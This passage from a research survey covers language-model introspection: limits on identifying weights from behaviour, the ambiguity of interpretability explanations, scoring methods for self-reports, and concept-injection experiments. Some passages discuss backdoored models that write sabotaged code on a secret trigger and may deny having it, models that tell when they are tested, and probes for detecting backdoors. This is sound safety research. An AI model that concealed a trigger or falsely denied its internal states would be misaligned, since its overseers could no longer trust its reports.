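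The answer also depends on which networks are candidates. A network with two hidden units that each contribute 3x for positive x would also output 6x. Switching off one hidden unit at x = 1 would make the output 0 in the original network and 3 in the new one, so an observer who doesn't know how many hidden units there are can't predict the result from behaviour.

### The limit applies to the model too

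Asking a model about a property that outsiders can't observe doesn't settle the matter, because the model's self-report is an output and therefore part of its policy. Suppose two language models have the same policy but differ in g. When asked "What is your g?", both give each possible answer with the same probability, even though any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. If a developer turned one model into the other, g would change but the report would not, so the report would not be grounded in that difference.

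Therefore, no model can be introspective about every property of its weights. The ways around this limit all change the setup. A tool that opened the weights file would put the numbers into the model's input, so the two models would no longer receive the same text. Concept injection alters the computation during a run, so it can also change the outputs. In practice, training might produce only some of the possible settings. A model could then be right about g because models like it usually have the value it reports, but it would be wrong if someone rescaled its weights.

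### How much the complete policy reveals

For some networks, behaviour reveals nearly everything about the internals. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) studies networks whose hidden units apply the ReLU function, max(0, u), as in the two-weight network. Two kinds of change never affect what such a network computes. One can renumber the units within a layer, or multiply all the weights into a unit by some positive c and divide all the weights out of it by c. Going from (2, 3) to (6, 1) in the two-weight network is a rescaling with c = 3.

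Phuong and Lampert prove that a network's function sometimes determines its weights, up to renumbering its units and rescaling their weights. Their theorem covers architectures with a single output, at least two units in each hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. For each of these architectures, they construct a network and show that any other network of the same architecture that computes the same function must have the same weights in this sense, unless it is one of a few degenerate cases.

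The proof uses the shape of the function a ReLU network computes, which consists of flat pieces that meet along folds. Each fold marks where some hidden unit switches on or off. A first-layer unit makes a straight fold, and the fold's position gives the unit's weights up to a scale factor. Folds from later layers bend where they cross folds from earlier layers, so with enough crossings an observer can work out which layer each fold came from. In networks with few crossings this can be impossible, so the theorem guarantees only that suitable networks exist. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which the same conclusion holds. For networks that use tanh, a smoother function, Phuong and Lampert cite a 1994 proof that the function determines both the architecture and the weights, with the weights determined up to renumbering the units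 and changing signs.

In these cases, the complete policy leaves only two things undetermined: the numbering of the units and the scale on which each one works. Questions about a model's internals often depend on one or the other.

### Numbering and scale in language models

A model's behaviour does not determine the answer to "Which of your neurons represents France?" Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, reordered the entries of the vectors that pass between a model's layers, reversed the signs of some, and adjusted the surrounding weights to match. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the token scores by about 0.0001 at most, which is rounding error. If entry 17 became entry 203, a model that correctly answered "17" before the change would still answer "17" afterwards, and would be wrong. Sweeney calls the question "which neuron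 is this?" ill-posed until someone specifies a numbering.

One can also rotate the whole space of these vectors, which spreads each old entry over many new ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a suitable rotation preserves a language model's outputs on every input, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to compress models. But a rotation leaves some internal facts unchanged. If a vector v stands for France, it rotates along with the activation h, and the dot product h·v stays the same. So the answer to "Is the concept of France active?" also stays the same, even though the numbers in v have all changed.

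A model's behaviour does not determine how a common measure ranks the importance of its attention heads. A transformer divides its attention step into heads, and each head computes how much to draw from each position by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. If a developer multiplies the weights behind a head's queries by c and divides those behind its keys by c, the head's output stays the same, but the gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to each weight, change. Engineers often use the size of the gradients to decide which heads matter. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that such rescaling can put the heads in any order of importance by this measure.

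Kim also shows that this can affect real decisions. Two equivalent versions of a film-review classifier made identical predictions, but using their gradients to choose 22 heads to remove produced lists that differed in four heads. After the removal, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing. Kim calls the problem "a failure of identifiability, not of measurement precision". Some model compression methods routinely rescale weights, so the problem can arise unintentionally.

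This matters for weight introspection because one of Naphade and colleagues' examples is identifying a model's dominant mechanisms. That question has no definite answer until someone defines "dominant", and some definitions are unsuitable. Kim found that measuring the effect of removing a head led to the same choices in both versions in every test, so a model could sensibly try to report that effect.

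Still, passing such a test shows only that the answer survives the changes Kim tried, which doesn't prove that the complete policy settles the question. Sweeney describes a family of changes that preserve a transformer's function but doesn't claim to have found all such changes.

### Several explanations for the same weights

So far, g has had one definite value for each setting of the weights. An explanation of how a model works may not have one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

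Interpretability researchers often start by looking for a circuit that still gives the right answers when they remove the rest of the network, and then ask what each unit does. In the XOR network, 85 circuits gave perfect answers. The activations in each circuit were consistent with an average of 535.8 ways of reading its units as logic gates. Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for units that correspond to its steps. They test the match by activation patching, checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed this test perfectly, and they matched the network in a total of 159 ways.

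As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, so models that learn many tasks may have fewer. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

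These are toy networks, and XOR has only four input combinations, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The counts may exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models could be different but think someone would have to show why.

If the problem does carry over, a model's description of its own algorithm and an incompatible description could both pass every standard test. Reading all the weights wouldn't decide between them, because both descriptions pass the tests on the same weights. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it, just as physicists can use either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. Anyone who wants the one true explanation needs stricter tests, such as a requirement to justify each omission.

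### Whether policy introspection is a subset

The criterion helps assess Naphade and colleagues' claim that policy introspection is a subset of mechanistic introspection. As a claim about questions, it is correct, because the weights determine the policy. Someone who knew θ and had unlimited computing power could answer every question about π. The reverse isn't true, since knowing that the toy network outputs 6x doesn't reveal its hidden activation.

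However, a question can be about θ and still be answerable without internal access. "What is the product of your weights?" is about θ, but every network in the example with the same policy has the same product, so the question is effectively about behaviour. A correct self-report of the product is no better evidence of access to internals than a correct prediction of the output at x = 1.

The subset claim also doesn't imply that mechanistic questions are harder than policy questions. If policy questions are a subset of mechanistic ones, every hard policy question is also a hard mechanistic question. Some questions about internals are easy, at least for an engineer with the right tools. To find out whether a unit's activation exceeds a threshold on the current input, the engineer compares two numbers. Measuring the average toxicity of a model's next thousand replies takes far more work. Which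 question is easier for the model itself depends on what information reaches the layers that produce its answer.

Success on one question about oneself doesn't imply success on another. On Introspect-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of ten models at predicting a word of its answer and at predicting its conclusions about ethical dilemmas. But it identified the prompt behind a given answer only 42.19% of the time, compared with 60.69% for Grok 4.1 Fast. If skill doesn't carry over reliably between questions about the policy, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to questions about weights. Naphade and colleagues say that mechanistic introspection is very limited even in large models, and they leave its evaluation to later work.

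Knowledge of mechanisms doesn't easily turn into knowledge of behaviour either, although θ fixes π. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues that mechanistic findings are hard to translate into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. Barez and colleagues give some reasons. An analysis may find one computation that contributes to a behaviour and miss others. Also, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while much of the behaviour people care about unfolds over many. A model that correctly described one of its circuits might therefore still be unable to say what it would do.

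### The complete policy and the part that anyone sees

The criterion assumes an observer who knows the complete policy, but nobody ever does, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. Basse and Bojinov quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 insisted on separating problems caused by finite samples from limits that would remain with infinitely many observations. The division between w₁ and w₂ would stay unknown even then, but much of what developers worry about is a problem of finite samples.

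Suppose a model writes sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. This behaviour meets the criterion because any model with the same policy would respond to the phrase in the same way. But testers may never try the phrase. Srivastava (2026) explains in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if each sampled prompt has a probability ε of containing the trigger, finding it takes 1/ε prompts on average. If ε is one in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 99% chance of missing the trigger, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about three million prompts. This is why Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that, when models can tell they are being tested, finite evidence can fit several hypotheses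 that agree on every tested input but differ on others.

Agreement on a sample also leaves far more freedom in the weights than agreement on every input. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) studied small networks that classify handwritten digits, looking for directions in which they could change one layer's weights slightly without affecting the outputs on 10,000 images. In the second and third hidden layers, these made up between 16% and 64% of all directions. Much of the freedom came from hidden units that are off for many images. Changing the weights into such a unit doesn't affect the outputs for those images, but it may affect the output for a new image that switches the unit on, so two networks could agree on all 10,000 images and disagree on another.

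Someone with the weights doesn't have to wait for the secret phrase to turn up by chance. The weights must somehow encode the response to the phrase, so searching them might reveal the phrase, though the search may not be easy. Access to internals can therefore matter in practice, even when the complete policy would answer the question in principle.

Asking the model could help because it takes one prompt to ask "Do you have a hidden trigger?" and perhaps millions to come across the trigger. If the answer depended on the weights that implement the trigger, it would be evidence about behaviour that sampling is unlikely to reach. But a model can have a trigger and deny it, so researchers have to plant triggers and ask about them to find out whether the answers are accurate.

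### What a report is about and where it comes from

The question "Do you have a hidden trigger?" is about behaviour, but a model might answer it using its activations or something it learned about itself in training. A report's subject and the source of its information can occur in almost any combination.

| Source of the information | Report about behaviour | Report about internals |
|---|---|---|
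| Running the model | A model writes out its answer and copies the second word | An observer finds a fold in a ReLU network's output and infers where a hidden unit switches on |
| Reading activations | A linear probe predicts that a planted backdoor will affect the reply | A model names a concept that researchers have injected into its activations |
| Reading weights | Someone who sees the weights 2 and 3 predicts an output of 6 at x = 1 | The same person predicts an output of 3 if the hidden activation is clamped to 1 |
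| Recalling a stored fact | A model says it is bad at arithmetic because its training data contained many corrections of its sums | A model says it is a transformer because its developer trained it to say so |

Barez and colleagues cite a real case in which linear probes predicted whether a backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99. Activations can therefore contain information about behaviour before it occurs. A person can read the toy network's weights as easily as its outputs, but a language model cannot look up its own weights.

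Policy and mechanistic introspection differ in what a model's report is about. Disputes about grounding and privileged access are mostly about where the report comes from, which a correct answer doesn't reveal. A model that says it is bad at arithmetic may be recalling a fact, or it may have detected its own uncertainty while working on a sum. Training the model to do arithmetic better could help separate these possibilities, because a report based on current uncertainty should change as the model improves.

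## Why mechanistic self-reports are harder to test

Naphade and colleagues can score the word-prediction task in Introspect-Bench just by running the model on the original question and comparing the K-th word of its reply with the prediction. A researcher can't check the claim "a feature for citrus fruit produced that word" this way. They need a separate experiment to find out what produced the word, and that experiment may give the wrong answer.

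Naphade and colleagues say they did not test mechanistic introspection because current models have limited ability and their own computing budget was small. They offer no measurements to support the first reason. Access would also have been a problem, because they used OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many companies' models and returns text, and seven of the ten models on the benchmark are closed. Nobody outside the companies that own those seven could have checked a claim about those models' activations.

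### Three sources of reference answers

Researchers can get a reference answer by changing something inside the model and asking it about the change. Ferrara alters a single object, such as the vector at one layer or the output of one attention head, by zeroing it, scaling it, adding noise or replacing it with another activation, and so knows what changed, where and by how much. But these changes are artificial, and a model that can report them may be unable to report anything about its undisturbed computation. Ferrara concedes that the design provides only indirect evidence of that ability. Conversely, a model with some access to its ordinary states might not recognise an event that never occurred in its training. Researchers who know what they changed may also not know its effect, because later layers can compensate for a disabled component, so a large change sometimes barely affects the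 output.

Interpretability tools can supply reference answers about states that occur naturally, but the score then measures agreement with the tool. Li, Guo and colleagues traced many of their explainer's worst scores to poor labels in the database they used as a reference. They also had a language model predict features' activity from descriptions, and the explainer's descriptions scored 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the database's labels. Some descriptions that differed from the reference were therefore probably better than it, but would count as errors when compared with it.

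The model that judges which description is better also makes errors. In 100 comparisons, it had the same preference as a human 64 times, although it had the opposite preference only three times. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* raises a further concern about transcoders, which replace parts of a model with a separately trained approximation. A feature found with a transcoder may belong to the approximation rather than the model.

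Researchers can also use fine-tuning to train a chosen behaviour into a model, as Atkinson and colleagues did with their characters' preferences, so that they know what they intended the model to learn. This is less artificial than altering activations because nobody interferes with the model while it answers. But a model may learn something slightly different from what its trainers intended, so Atkinson and colleagues scored reports against the model's actual choices.

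The main weakness is that the reference describes behaviour. It specifies which washing machine the model will prefer, but many settings of the weights could produce the same preferences. The researchers did not choose among these settings, so they had to look for the mechanism afterwards. Still, as they point out, validating a measure of what happens inside a model requires a setting where the right answers are known, and planted behaviour provides one.

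### Missing words and stale labels

A model learns its vocabulary from human writing, which has few words for the objects inside a network. A model might detect that a particular direction in layer 20 was unusually active but have no name for it. A label like "neuron 19 in layer 5" is precise but useless to most people, and Belinda Li suggests that humans and models may need to invent a shared vocabulary.

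The lack of names also makes answers harder to score. Ferrara wanted to ask models which concept an intervention had removed, but zeroing a vector doesn't remove any single named concept, so no answer could be right or wrong. The questions about location had right answers, but models declined to name a layer in about four out of five trials.

One solution is to limit the model to a fixed set of answers. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, the prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers add a concept vector to the activations at one of the words, or at none, and the model must answer with that word's label or "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so no other model has to judge a free-form reply, and the tested model can't look for clues in text it has already written.

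The choice of labels still affects the answers. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" on 97% of untouched runs when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but on 13% when they were digits in random order. The format also limits the question to where the change was, because the labels can't express what it was.

Another problem is that training a model to explain itself changes the model, so the explanations it is learning may stop being true. Suppose switching off a certain attention head changes the model's answer to some question, and researchers use that fact as a training label. Several thousand training steps later, the model may no longer rely on that head. Belinda Li describes three options: generate new labels continuously, generate them at intervals, or keep the old ones and hope that the model doesn't change much.

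Labels about behaviour also become outdated, but researchers can update them by running the model again. Updating labels about mechanisms requires repeating the interpretability experiments. If researchers don't repeat them, they may penalise correct descriptions of the model's current state and reward the model for describing its old one. Li, Guo and colleagues avoided this by freezing the target model and training a separate copy to explain it.

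### Scoring a yes-or-no report

Suppose researchers alter a model's activations in 100 runs and ask each time whether anything changed. The model answers "yes" every time, so it has detected every change. But it may say "yes" whatever happens. To find out, researchers add sham runs, in which they ask the same question without altering anything. The hit rate, H, is the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sham runs in which it does. A standard measure of how well the model tells the two apart is

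d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, for example, and 0.84 becomes about 1.

Researchers can also calculate the AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. If g is the strength of a report, such as the probability the model gives that something changed, then

AUROC = P(g altered > g sham) + ½ P(g altered = g sham).

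For plain answers, g is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The table works through four hypothetical models.

| How the model answers | H | F | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Yes" more often after a change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Almost always "no" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.505 |

The model that always says "yes" detects every alteration but doesn't discriminate between altered and sham runs. Since Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, Ferrara replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of runs. With 100 runs of each kind, both rates become 0.995, both terms in the formula for d′ become 2.58, and d′ is 0. Every comparison between an altered run and a sham run is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

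With H = 0.6 and F = 0.2, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.09. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a "yes" and a randomly chosen sham run gets a "no", plus half the chance that both get the same answer. The first chance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the second is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

The last model answers "yes" only one percentage point more often in altered runs than in sham runs, but its d′ is 0.27 because d′ converts the rates using the normal distribution, which enlarges differences between rates near 0 or 1. Ferrara therefore relies on the AUROC and the confidence interval when a model almost always gives the same answer.

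Unreadable answers complicate both measures. In one set of Ferrara's tests, 14.4% of answers were unusable after an intervention, compared with 11.1% in sham runs. Dropping them leaves a biased sample, while counting them as "no" penalises the altered runs more than the sham runs. Ferrara reports the results both ways.

### Rival explanations and the controls for them

Sham runs rule out a constant habit of saying "yes", but not one that the intervention creates. Adding a vector might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which could raise the rate from 0.2 to 0.6 and give a d′ of 1.09 even if the model had detected nothing. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* cites evidence that such a shift explains part of the success in earlier yes-or-no tests. Its ten labels guard against this, because leaning towards "yes" doesn't help a model pick the right position.

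The model might also be detecting damage in general rather than the particular change. To test this, researchers add a vector in a random direction and check whether the model reports it just as often. Earlier studies usually gave the random vector the same length as the real one. Ferrara argues that this control is too weak, because a random vector mostly misses the directions the model uses and so does less damage than a real one of the same length.

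Ferrara instead adjusts the random vector until it disturbs the model's next-token predictions as much as the real intervention does. The measure of disturbance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the original predictions p, the disturbed predictions q and their average m, it is

½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

It was difficult to match the damage done by the random change to that done by the real one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the random change scored 0.231 and the real one 0.234. In Mistral-7B, the random change scored 0.080 and the real one 0.057, so the control did about 40% more damage than the intervention. The other six models in the main comparison had only random vectors of a fixed length, so Qwen2.5-7B was the only one of the eight with the control as Ferrara designed it.

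If the model writes something before answering the question, it may also notice that its own text looks odd. To control for this, Ferrara uses a text-only observer, a separate, unaltered copy of the model that sees the visible text and answers the same questions in the third person. The model's report has to be more accurate than the observer's to count as evidence that the model did more than read its own text.

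Ideally, researchers would compare a model's self-report with the best of three observers: an unaltered copy, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on similar outputs. Ferrara's main tests used only the copy. That is enough for a negative result, since a report that can't beat the copy, the weakest observer, won't beat the best one, but a positive result would need all three. When the question comes before the model has written anything, the observer has only the prompt.

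Some tests leave the model unaltered and ask it to predict labels that researchers have computed from its activations. In these tests, the model may be able to infer the label from the input alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues that used short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". In one version, the label depended on where the model's activations fell along the direction in which they varied most. After seeing labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences better than chance, as if it could read its own activations.

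Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unprocessed word vectors that enter the model's first layer, and these classifiers did at least as well as the model. In another version, the labels came from a probe for ethical violations. When the researchers shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the probe, so that its output was unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

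If a text-only classifier succeeds, the test can't distinguish reading activations from reading words, though this doesn't prove that the model relied on the same clues as the classifier. Researchers don't need this control when they alter activations and keep the text fixed, because altered and sham runs then have the same input.

A model's failure to report a change needs its own controls, because the change may have left no trace to report, or the test may be too crude to register a correct report. Ferrara checks for a trace with a linear probe, and checks the test by running it on a model fine-tuned to report such changes. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) uses similar checks for an injected pain state. The state was still readable where the model forms its answer, and the model could be trained to name it, so neither problem explains why models without that training almost never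 reported it more often than in matched controls.

### What the controls leave open

Researchers disagree about whether a model that notices something is wrong is introspecting. Singh and colleagues treat such noticing as an alternative explanation to introspection. In a test with only altered and sham runs, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same runs. They therefore add runs in which they don't alter the model's activations but the prompt tells it that it is obsessed with some concept. A model that specifically detects tampering should distinguish these runs from altered ones.

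*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the contrast. It counts detecting a change that originates inside the model as introspective access, provided that the report is grounded and internal and that the change doesn't simply translate into the answer. The disagreement matters to a developer deciding how to respond to a report. If strange prompts can trigger the same report as tampering, the report may still be useful, but the developer can't tell from it which of them occurred.

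The hardest explanation to exclude is that the injected vector produces the answer directly. If researchers inject a vector for "arithmetic", the model may name arithmetic merely because the vector makes that word more likely, as in Lindsey's "love" example. Sham runs and random vectors wouldn't produce that word, and an observer who saw only the prompt couldn't guess it, so the report would pass all of these controls even if no part of the model had detected the change. Ferrara calls this direct effect first-order leakage, and contrasts it with a report that depends on one part of the computation reading the state of another.

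The intervention may also change how the model processes the question, so that it answers a slightly different one. Researchers can prevent this by ending the intervention before the question begins. To limit leakage, Ferrara proposes weakening the intervention until it hardly affects the model's predictions, and estimating

m₀ = lim [P("yes" | altered, D) − P("yes" | sham)] as D → 0,

where D is the average disturbance to the next-token predictions. If the model still reports the change at that point, damage to its output can't be the explanation. Ferrara doesn't give an estimate, partly because the reports were so close to chance and partly because the study hadn't yet identified the runs in which the altered object contributed to the answer. Even a clear result would not fully separate leakage from access, since a change too small to affect ordinary predictions might still tip the answer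 to a question about it. To separate them, researchers also have to trace how the altered state reaches the report inside the model.

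## What models can report about their activations

Researchers usually test activation introspection by changing a model's activations and asking the model about the change. A correct report depends on three things, and some can hold without the others. First, the change has to leave information in the activations where the model forms its answer, which researchers can check with a linear probe. Second, the model has to detect the change, meaning that it reports one when it happened and not otherwise. Third, the model may also have to identify the change, by naming the added concept or saying where the change was. For example, if researchers inject a vector for "bread", a probe might detect the injection in every run while the model reports no change, or the model might correctly report a change but name the concept as "apple".

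### Concept injection in Claude models

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Jack Lindsey first published in October 2025, set the pattern for these tests. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey prompted a model with "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it would have replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector at a single layer, from just before the question through the reply.

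Another model judged the replies, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, claimed detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. For 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. That layer was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey ran the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 was the newest model tested, and later models may behave differently.

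None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 runs without an injection. With that many runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some unreleased variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, gave many false alarms. Models with only pretraining also gave many and showed no net ability to detect injections.

At low strengths, the model usually failed to detect the injection. Sometimes it denied having an injected thought in a reply that the vector had influenced. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply, and the model might state that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In the last two cases, information about the concept reached the output without the model detecting the injection.

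Lindsey also checked whether injections simply make the model say yes. The same vectors did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer is no. The length of the vector doesn't explain the result either. Vectors in random directions had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before the model noticed any, and even then it noticed only 9 in 100. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, but the words the model named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Nobody knows what the reverse of "bread" means to a model, so the guesses can't be scored. Still, the results suggest that a model can detect a vector that doesn't represent any concept it can name.

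The explanation in the prompt affected the results. When Lindsey omitted it and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies seemed to reflect the injected concept.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's success rate combines detection and identification. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models and measured the two separately. The table shows the rates by injection layer, excluding garbled and off-topic replies.

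| Model | Detection | Correct identification | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen said "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong identifications, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect related mistakes, such as "toast" for "bread". Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

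Lederman and Mahowald then looked for changes that affect one ability more than the other. In one test, they edited the conversation so that the model had replied to the instructions with the injected word, "Bread.", instead of "Ok." This clue raised Qwen's correct identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Without an injection, neither model reported a thought even with the edited reply, so the word alone did not cause the detections.

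In another test, the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to write. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers Qwen mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. Together, these results suggest that the model first detects something unusual and that the vector then gradually steers the text toward the right word, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

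Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic. There is good evidence that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept, but this doesn't show that the model lacks information about the concept. They cite a study by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that a model's stored activations still distinguish the injected concept from others in a list after the injection has ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may persist without being available to whatever produces the report.

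The controls also make the detection rates less impressive. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it reported injections in itself clearly more often than in another model, injections led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also said in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers, Qwen still reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims, so a tendency to accept strange claims explains only part of the effect.

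Conversely, a model's answers can omit information that its activations contain. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to runs in which a model denied that an injection had occurred. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection, but later layers brought it back down. Injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was "no", so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

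### How an injection changes the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism behind detection, mainly in Gemma3-27B. They first tested the simplest explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. Suppose the model claims detection whenever

v·d > c,

where v is the injected vector, d is the "yes" direction and c is a positive threshold. For two concepts with vectors a and b, the researchers can inject either a − b or b − a. The dot products of these two vectors with d have opposite signs, so at most one of the vectors could trigger detection. Among 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected well, both triggered it 23.3% of the time. Among pairs that it detected poorly, both did so 3.2% of the time.

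A second test split each concept vector into two parts. The first was its component along the direction that best separated well-detected from poorly detected concepts on average, and the second was the remainder. Replacing the first part of a well-detected concept's vector with that of a poorly detected one reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the second part instead reduced it to 44.4%. Detection therefore depends substantially on this one direction, but also on the rest of the vector.

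The researchers propose a two-stage mechanism. In the layers soon after the injection, "evidence carrier" features respond to disturbances, and each becomes more active as the activations move further in a particular direction. These features then suppress "gate" features, which promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress a common set of gates. When the gates are suppressed, the model is less inclined to answer "No" and may report a thought. A perceptron about 70% of the way through the network has the largest effect. When the researchers replaced its output with the average from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits the dissociation in Qwen and Llama.

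This account helps explain why detection is hard to distinguish from a readiness to say yes. If the same gates support the answer "No" to many kinds of question, suppressing them could also lead to false claims, such as Qwen's claim to feel hands. The model would be responding to a real internal disturbance in both cases, but only one answer would be correct.

The reliable "No" comes from training after pretraining. The pretrained version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of untouched runs and in about 40% of runs with an injection at most strengths. Macar and colleagues looked for the kind of training responsible using OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released copies from every stage. They found that the model could not tell the two kinds of run apart after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. This ability appeared after direct preference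 optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of replies to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They then gave the supervised version several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of better and worse replies | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating the better replies only | −13.5 |
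| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The subject of the replies hardly mattered. Training on pairs from any single domain gave the model some ability to discriminate, so it doesn't need examples of introspection to learn this. The experiments don't explain why contrasting two replies has this effect but imitating the better one does not.

Training can also suppress correct reports. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having internal states when they learn to refuse requests. They removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, which raised detection at a fairly low injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%. Detection with correct identification rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points and detection with identification by 55 on concepts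 that were not in the vector's training, without more false alarms. Low detection rates in ordinary models are therefore partly due to learned denial.

One of Macar and colleagues' prompts provides further evidence on whether models say yes in order to talk about the injected concept. It rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. Gemma and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates and gave no false alarms.

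### Tampering or mere strangeness

Singh and colleagues tested whether models report tampering specifically or any unusual state by comparing injections with prompts telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or no disturbance, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms on normal runs and a fair number of correct detections. But they also classified many of the obsession prompts as injections.

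With only two choices, a model that detected something odd about the prompt had no correct answer to give. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that its activations had changed. Qwen also failed, mostly answering "no disturbance". Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices but failed with three.

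This is good evidence that these models don't specifically detect tampering, but weaker evidence that they have no access to their states, because the test requires them to identify where a state came from. An instruction to be obsessed with poetry presumably also changes the activations, perhaps much as a poetry vector does. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor the content of its states without being able to identify their source.

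Some results suggest that models can distinguish an injected word from the text they are reading. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers injected a word such as "bread" while a Claude model read an unrelated sentence. The model could often say "bread" when asked what word it was thinking about, and could still copy the sentence when asked to repeat it. Every model performed well above chance. However, each question specified whether to report the injected word or the sentence, so the models did not have to work out for themselves which was injected.

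*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* includes a control for its ten-word task that puts the concept word itself at one of the ten positions, without an injection. Models rarely named that position, so an out-of-place word in the text doesn't have the same effect as an injected vector. But such a word is much less odd than an instruction to be obsessed, so the control answers only part of the objection.

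### No detection in eight smaller models

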